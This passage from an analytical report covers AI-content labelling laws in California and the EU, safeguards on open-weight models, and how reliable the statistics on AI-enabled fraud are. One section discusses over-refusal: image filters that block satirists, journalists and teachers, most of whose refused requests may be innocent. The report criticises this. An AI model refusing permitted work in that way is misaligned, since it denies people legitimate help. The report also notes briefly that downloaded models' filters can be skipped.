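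The early evidence is incomplete but suggests poor compliance. Just over two weeks after the law took effect, Gonzalez (2026), in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, reported that some of the required tools were missing. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found in October that most chatbots were not looking for the labels. This is a serious practical failing, since people will ask the chatbot they already have open, but it does not necessarily break the law. As first enacted, the law required a company to provide a tool that recognises its own output, but did not require its chatbot to recognise output from other companies' systems.

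Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for obvious satire and art they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The experts who led work on the EU's voluntary code for marking and detection say in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that the EU and California rules are aligned. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act appears to have given generators already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty. If so, most of the popular ones have been bound by it for only a few days, which is too short a time to judge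 whether their makers comply.

### Open-weight models and purpose-built apps

A safeguard protects only against misuse of the product that contains it. When OpenAI makes ChatGPT draw cartoons, the change affects every user at once because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. But when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, filters and watermarks are usually separate steps that they can skip, and further training can make the model less likely to refuse.

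Purpose-built apps are a different problem, because their makers could add safeguards but have a commercial reason not to. A nudification service, for example, sells the images that safeguards would block. California's law now nominally covers such an app, but a label would do little to help the person in the picture, as with the Grok images.

Legislators can regulate some of the sites that distribute open-weight models. The 2025 amendment to California's law covers "hosting platforms", which the National Law Review describes as websites or applications that offer a generative system's source code or model weights for download. From 2027, these platforms may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures. That should make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people already have.

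Safeguards in the big products still have some use. A foreign intelligence service will use whichever tool suits it, so the available generator with the weakest safeguards matters most. But someone who wants to share an inflammatory picture on a whim is more likely to give up when a familiar app refuses the request. The sudden rise and fall in Grok's sexualised images suggests that there are many such people.

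### What over-refusal costs

Stricter refusals also affect people with good reasons for asking, because their requests can look exactly like a propagandist's. A satirist needs to show a recognisable politician in a situation that never happened. A journalist may want to reconstruct a fake to explain how it was made, and a teacher may want realistic examples for a lesson on spotting fakes.

The base rate also affects the share of refusals that are mistaken. If 1% of requests for political images come from people who mean to deceive, and a filter has the same error rates as the detector above, about 84% of the requests it refuses will be innocent. The true share of deceivers is unknown. Companies sometimes publish how many requests they refused, but seldom how many of those they should have granted.

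A complete ban on depicting politicians would be easy to enforce but would block a lot of legitimate speech. Robinson's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* discusses an AI-made campaign video by Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, which was not meant to fool anyone. A ban with no exception for consent would have stopped Cuomo from using his own likeness. Anika Collier Navaroli, a journalism professor at Columbia, objects that such videos normalise a technique that will do damage when used maliciously. Her concern is reasonable when applied to campaigns, but it does little to justify restricting cartoonists.

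ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is a sensible compromise for satire, because a drawing can mock an official without being mistaken for evidence. The switch is less useful to the teacher, whose lesson depends on realism. Companies could give newsrooms and schools wider access after checking who they are, much as some already do for cybersecurity products. Established institutions would pass such a check easily, but a satirist who works alone or under a pseudonym might not.

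## Is AI-enabled crime growing? What the counts can show

Finding out whether AI-enabled crime is growing requires counts of actual crimes, made in the same way over several years. Tests of safeguards can't show this. Criminals almost certainly use AI more than they did in 2022, and reported losses from internet crime have roughly doubled since then, but the available figures don't show how much the greater use of AI contributed to the increase in losses.

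### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects victims' reports online. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these in 2025, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,700.

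Roughly two-thirds of that difference comes from the kinds of crime involved. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other crimes, with or without AI. It made up 19% of AI complaints but 7% of all complaints, and its $632 million was 71% of the AI losses. If the investment frauds and the other crimes in the AI complaints had each caused their usual average loss, the overall average for AI complaints would still have been about $33,600.

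The average loss in investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI was $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment fraud complaints. AI may have helped fraudsters take more, but people who lose more may also describe the fraud in greater detail and so be more likely to mention AI.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
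| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The shares for individual crimes are rough, because the FBI's breakdown gives no crime type for about 8,900 of the AI complaints.

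One year of data cannot show a trend, and the FBI did not record AI complaints in 2023 or 2024. Its figures for total losses go back further, but they show no obvious turning point when chatbots arrived. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, and then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, the yearly increase grew from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all $893 million in AI losses depended on AI and were new in 2025, they would explain only about a fifth of that year's increase. AI could explain more only if victims often fail to mention it, which is likely.

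### What victims can and cannot see

Researchers who count AI-made attack ads or sexualised images can examine the material itself, but for fraud, the FBI mostly has to rely on what the victim noticed. It labels a complaint "AI related" if the complaint contains a reference to AI, which does not necessarily mean that the criminal used AI.

A scam can involve AI only as the product it claims to sell. *Testimony of Ari Redbord* (2025) describes a scam in which a deepfake of Elon Musk promoted a supposedly AI-driven trading platform. If a similar scam used no deepfake, a victim might still mention AI, and the FBI would count the complaint as AI-related. Some victims must also mistake a human voice for an AI clone.

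The opposite mistake, failing to report AI that was used, is probably much more common. Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, although language models had matched human experts at writing phishing emails by 2024. Readers can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or AI wrote it. The figure is almost as low for business email compromise, which covers most frauds like the one at Arup. Deepfakes of bosses may really be rare, but fraudsters can also use AI to write ordinary emails that impersonate a boss.

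Evidence from the scam compounds suggests that the undercount could be large. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. All 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. If that is close to typical, criminals used AI at some point in several billion dollars' worth of investment fraud, rather than $632 million. That figure would still not measure how much AI added to the losses, because the compounds also took large sums before they had ChatGPT.

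The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That is probably true, but the gap alone doesn't show it, because the gap would be the same if most of the frauds had not involved AI.

Counts of AI-enabled crime depend heavily on how victims are asked about AI. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI mention AI, but in a survey by the security firm Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said attackers had used it. The two groups of victims differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Age may also affect the counts. Of the complaints from people aged 60 and over, 1.6% mention AI, compared with 2.2% of all complaints. Criminals may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to notice or mention it.

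### Gallup's survey of victims

A survey can reach victims who never file a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 about the previous year. About 6% said they had personally lost money because a scammer deceived them, which corresponds to 15.1 million people. Their average loss was $4,371, for a total of about $68 billion. A few very large losses strongly affect that average, so the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion.

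Gallup then asked the 472 people whose household had lost money, "Did the scam include any of the following?" AI or a deepfake was one of the options, and 12% said the scam had included it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 15%.

If the 12% figure applies to all 15.1 million victims, about 1.8 million people thought they had encountered AI in a scam, roughly 80 times the number of AI complaints to the FBI. Much of this gap exists because most victims never report to the FBI, and because Gallup prompted people with a list, whereas many people who file a complaint may not think to mention AI.

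Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, so the 12% reflects their suspicions as much as actual AI use. AI scams would account for 12% of the $68 billion, or about $8 billion, only if their average loss matched that of scams overall, and in the FBI's data it did not.

### How $893 million became $6.3 billion

The Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumers' complaints, recorded about $16 billion in fraud losses in its 2025 financial year, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate. Fraud researchers agree that official totals are too low, but it is hard to work out by how much.

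The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), updated in July, estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for crimes involving AI. Both figures are the FBI's totals multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier is one divided by 0.14, because about 14% of financial fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had reported to law enforcement. The $6.3 billion therefore adds no information about AI to the FBI's count.

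The Consumer Federation of America's press release for the update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion total already includes that sum.

The method also assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, which Gallup's survey contradicts. Victims reported 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, but only 3% of those under $125. A simple example with invented victims shows the effect:

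- 900 people lose $100 each, and 27 of them (3%) report it.
- 100 people lose $10,000 each, and 20 of them (20%) report it.
- The true loss is $1.09 million, and the reported loss is $202,700.
- Only 47 of the 1,000 victims reported, so the method multiplies the reported loss by about 21 and arrives at $4.3 million, almost four times the true figure.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, including local police, so the share who tell the FBI is probably lower. The Consumer Federation of America calls its multiplier conservative and notes that some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%. Changing only the reporting rate to match those studies would raise the AI figure to between $18 billion and $22 billion.

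The overall estimate is closer to Gallup's than it looks. The Consumer Federation of America estimates $125.6 billion for online fraud alone. Excluding business email compromise, which mainly hits companies, leaves about $104 billion, towards the top of Gallup's interval. There is no comparable check for the AI figure, which would be right only if victims who don't complain are as likely to have noticed AI as those who complain.

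### The forecast of $40 billion by 2027

The most widely repeated forecast is from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

The forecast's starting figure must cover fraud of all kinds, because it is very close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023. Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, also gave $12.5 billion as the total US fraud loss for that year in an interview reported by Equipment Finance News. The forecast is therefore about fraud in general in a world where criminals have generative AI, but Biometric Update presented the $40 billion as losses from "generative AI-powered fraud".

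For the forecast, Deloitte's staff scored each of the FBI's 26 types of crime for its exposure to generative AI. They then assumed growth rates for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, so the forecast growth is mostly expert judgement. The Daily Hodl (2024) gave the base case as $30 billion, which suggests that $40 billion was the aggressive scenario. Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year doesn't quite produce that figure either, since it would turn $12.3 billion into about $37 billion by 2027.

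Total losses have grown quickly. If they keep rising at the 2025 rate of 26%, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027, above the reported base case. Deloitte's forecast would then look fairly accurate for fraud as a whole, but that would not show that AI caused the increase. One of its more specific predictions, that email fraud using generative AI would cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario, looks much too high. Business email compromise of every kind cost $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.7 billion in 2022.

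In a later forecast, Deloitte expects losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. This forecast uses different data and a narrower definition than the earlier one, so the two don't contradict each other, but the one with slower growth gets much less attention.

### Growth of several hundred per cent

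Several of the largest growth figures come from companies that trace cryptocurrency and sell their services to banks and police. Redbord of TRM Labs, one of these companies, told a US House subcommittee that reports of scams using generative AI had risen by 456% in the year to April 2025. He was counting reports to Chainabuse, TRM's scam-reporting website. That number would also rise if more people used the site or learned to recognise deepfakes.

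TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud* claims that "AI-enabled scam activity" rose roughly 500% in a year, without explaining what the company counted. It presents this figure alongside a rise of nearly 145% in illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025. But TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) attributes the rise in illicit flows mainly to two causes that have little to do with AI: sanctions, particularly on networks linked to Russia, and the company's improved ability to identify criminals' addresses.

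In August 2026, TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scored the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. The score is not the percentage of crimes that involve AI. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that another TRM measure, the share of scam reports that involve AI, has grown as much as 13-fold since 2022. A share is better evidence than a raw count because it does not automatically rise when more people visit the reporting website. However, TRM includes "AI-branded lures", so some of the growth may come from scams that use AI's popularity as bait.

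The Block also reports that by August, losses from deepfake scams in 2026 were already 263% higher than in all of 2025. Totals like this can depend on a handful of cases. In the first half of 2026, 4% of cryptocurrency hacks caused about 75% of the losses from such hacks.

TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* cites an even larger figure from TRM's competitor Chainalysis, a 1,400% rise in "AI-powered impersonation tactics". But the figure is for impersonation scams, which don't necessarily require AI. For example, a scammer can send a text message that claims to come from a bank without using it.

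Reported AI scams can grow much faster than fraud as a whole. According to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*, all cryptocurrency fraud grew by 17% that year. For example, if AI scams rose from 5 to 30, a 500% increase, while all scams rose from 100 to 117, scams without AI would have fallen from 95 to 87. There would be only 17 more scams in total, and much of the apparent growth in AI crime would come from criminals changing their methods or people noticing AI more often.

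The real figures cannot be combined this neatly because they come from different companies. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025, while TRM estimates about $30 billion. The difference is much larger than the yearly growth Chainalysis found.

### Police figures elsewhere and incident databases

Official figures from outside the United States are also hard to compare. Hong Kong counted three deepfake frauds in most of 2024, but it used a far narrower definition than INTERPOL did when it claimed that AI is linked to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. In the subtitle of its 2026 assessment, Europol lists encryption, proxies (services that hide where internet traffic comes from) and AI as things that are expanding cybercrime. Because all three are changing at once, a rise in total cybercrime cannot show how much each contributed.

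Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, are more useful for finding cases to investigate than for counting crimes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles, with AI-written summaries and explanations. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), records a whole year of Chainalysis statistics, including a 1,400% surge in cases and losses of $14 billion, as a single incident. A fraud against one company would also count as one incident. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of crimes, and it will rise whenever journalists write more about AI.

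### Separating more AI from more crime

Researchers need to measure how many people lose money to crime separately from how often the criminals used AI. An annual survey with unchanged questions would count these victims much better than complaints do. Gallup's survey could become one if the company repeats it.

To measure whether more criminals are using AI, investigators could take a random sample of solved cases each year and look for signs of AI use in seized phones, account logs and payment records. Solved cases are not typical, because careless criminals are easier to catch. But if the police kept working in much the same way, that bias would change little from year to year, and a rising share of cases involving AI would be evidence of wider use.

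If the share of cases involving AI rose while the number of victims stayed flat, criminals would mostly be using AI in place of older methods. If both rose, AI might be adding to crime, but so might cheaper advertising on social media or easier payments in cryptocurrency. Separating these causes requires comparing places or groups that AI affected differently.

One such comparison is between countries with different languages. Before good machine translation, foreign fraudsters probably found it harder to write convincingly in Finnish or Hungarian than in English. If AI removed that barrier, fraud should have grown faster after 2022 in Finland and Hungary than in Britain or Ireland. Banks could supply much of the data, because they hear about far more scams than the authorities do. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 55% of scams to a bank or other financial institution, but only 13% to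 the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

Records from inside criminal groups would allow a more direct test. Some compound workers kept lists of their targets, and police seize computers in raids. With enough of these records, researchers could compare how many victims each worker handled and how much money each worker took before and after a compound adopted a chatbot or lost its accounts.

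Comparing AI-enabled crime with crime that does not use AI will become harder as AI becomes a normal writing tool. The FBI's category of "cyber-enabled fraud", which covers fraud committed with the internet or other technology, already accounts for 85% of all reported losses. If "AI-enabled fraud" becomes as broad, its total could rise more than tenfold without any increase in crime.
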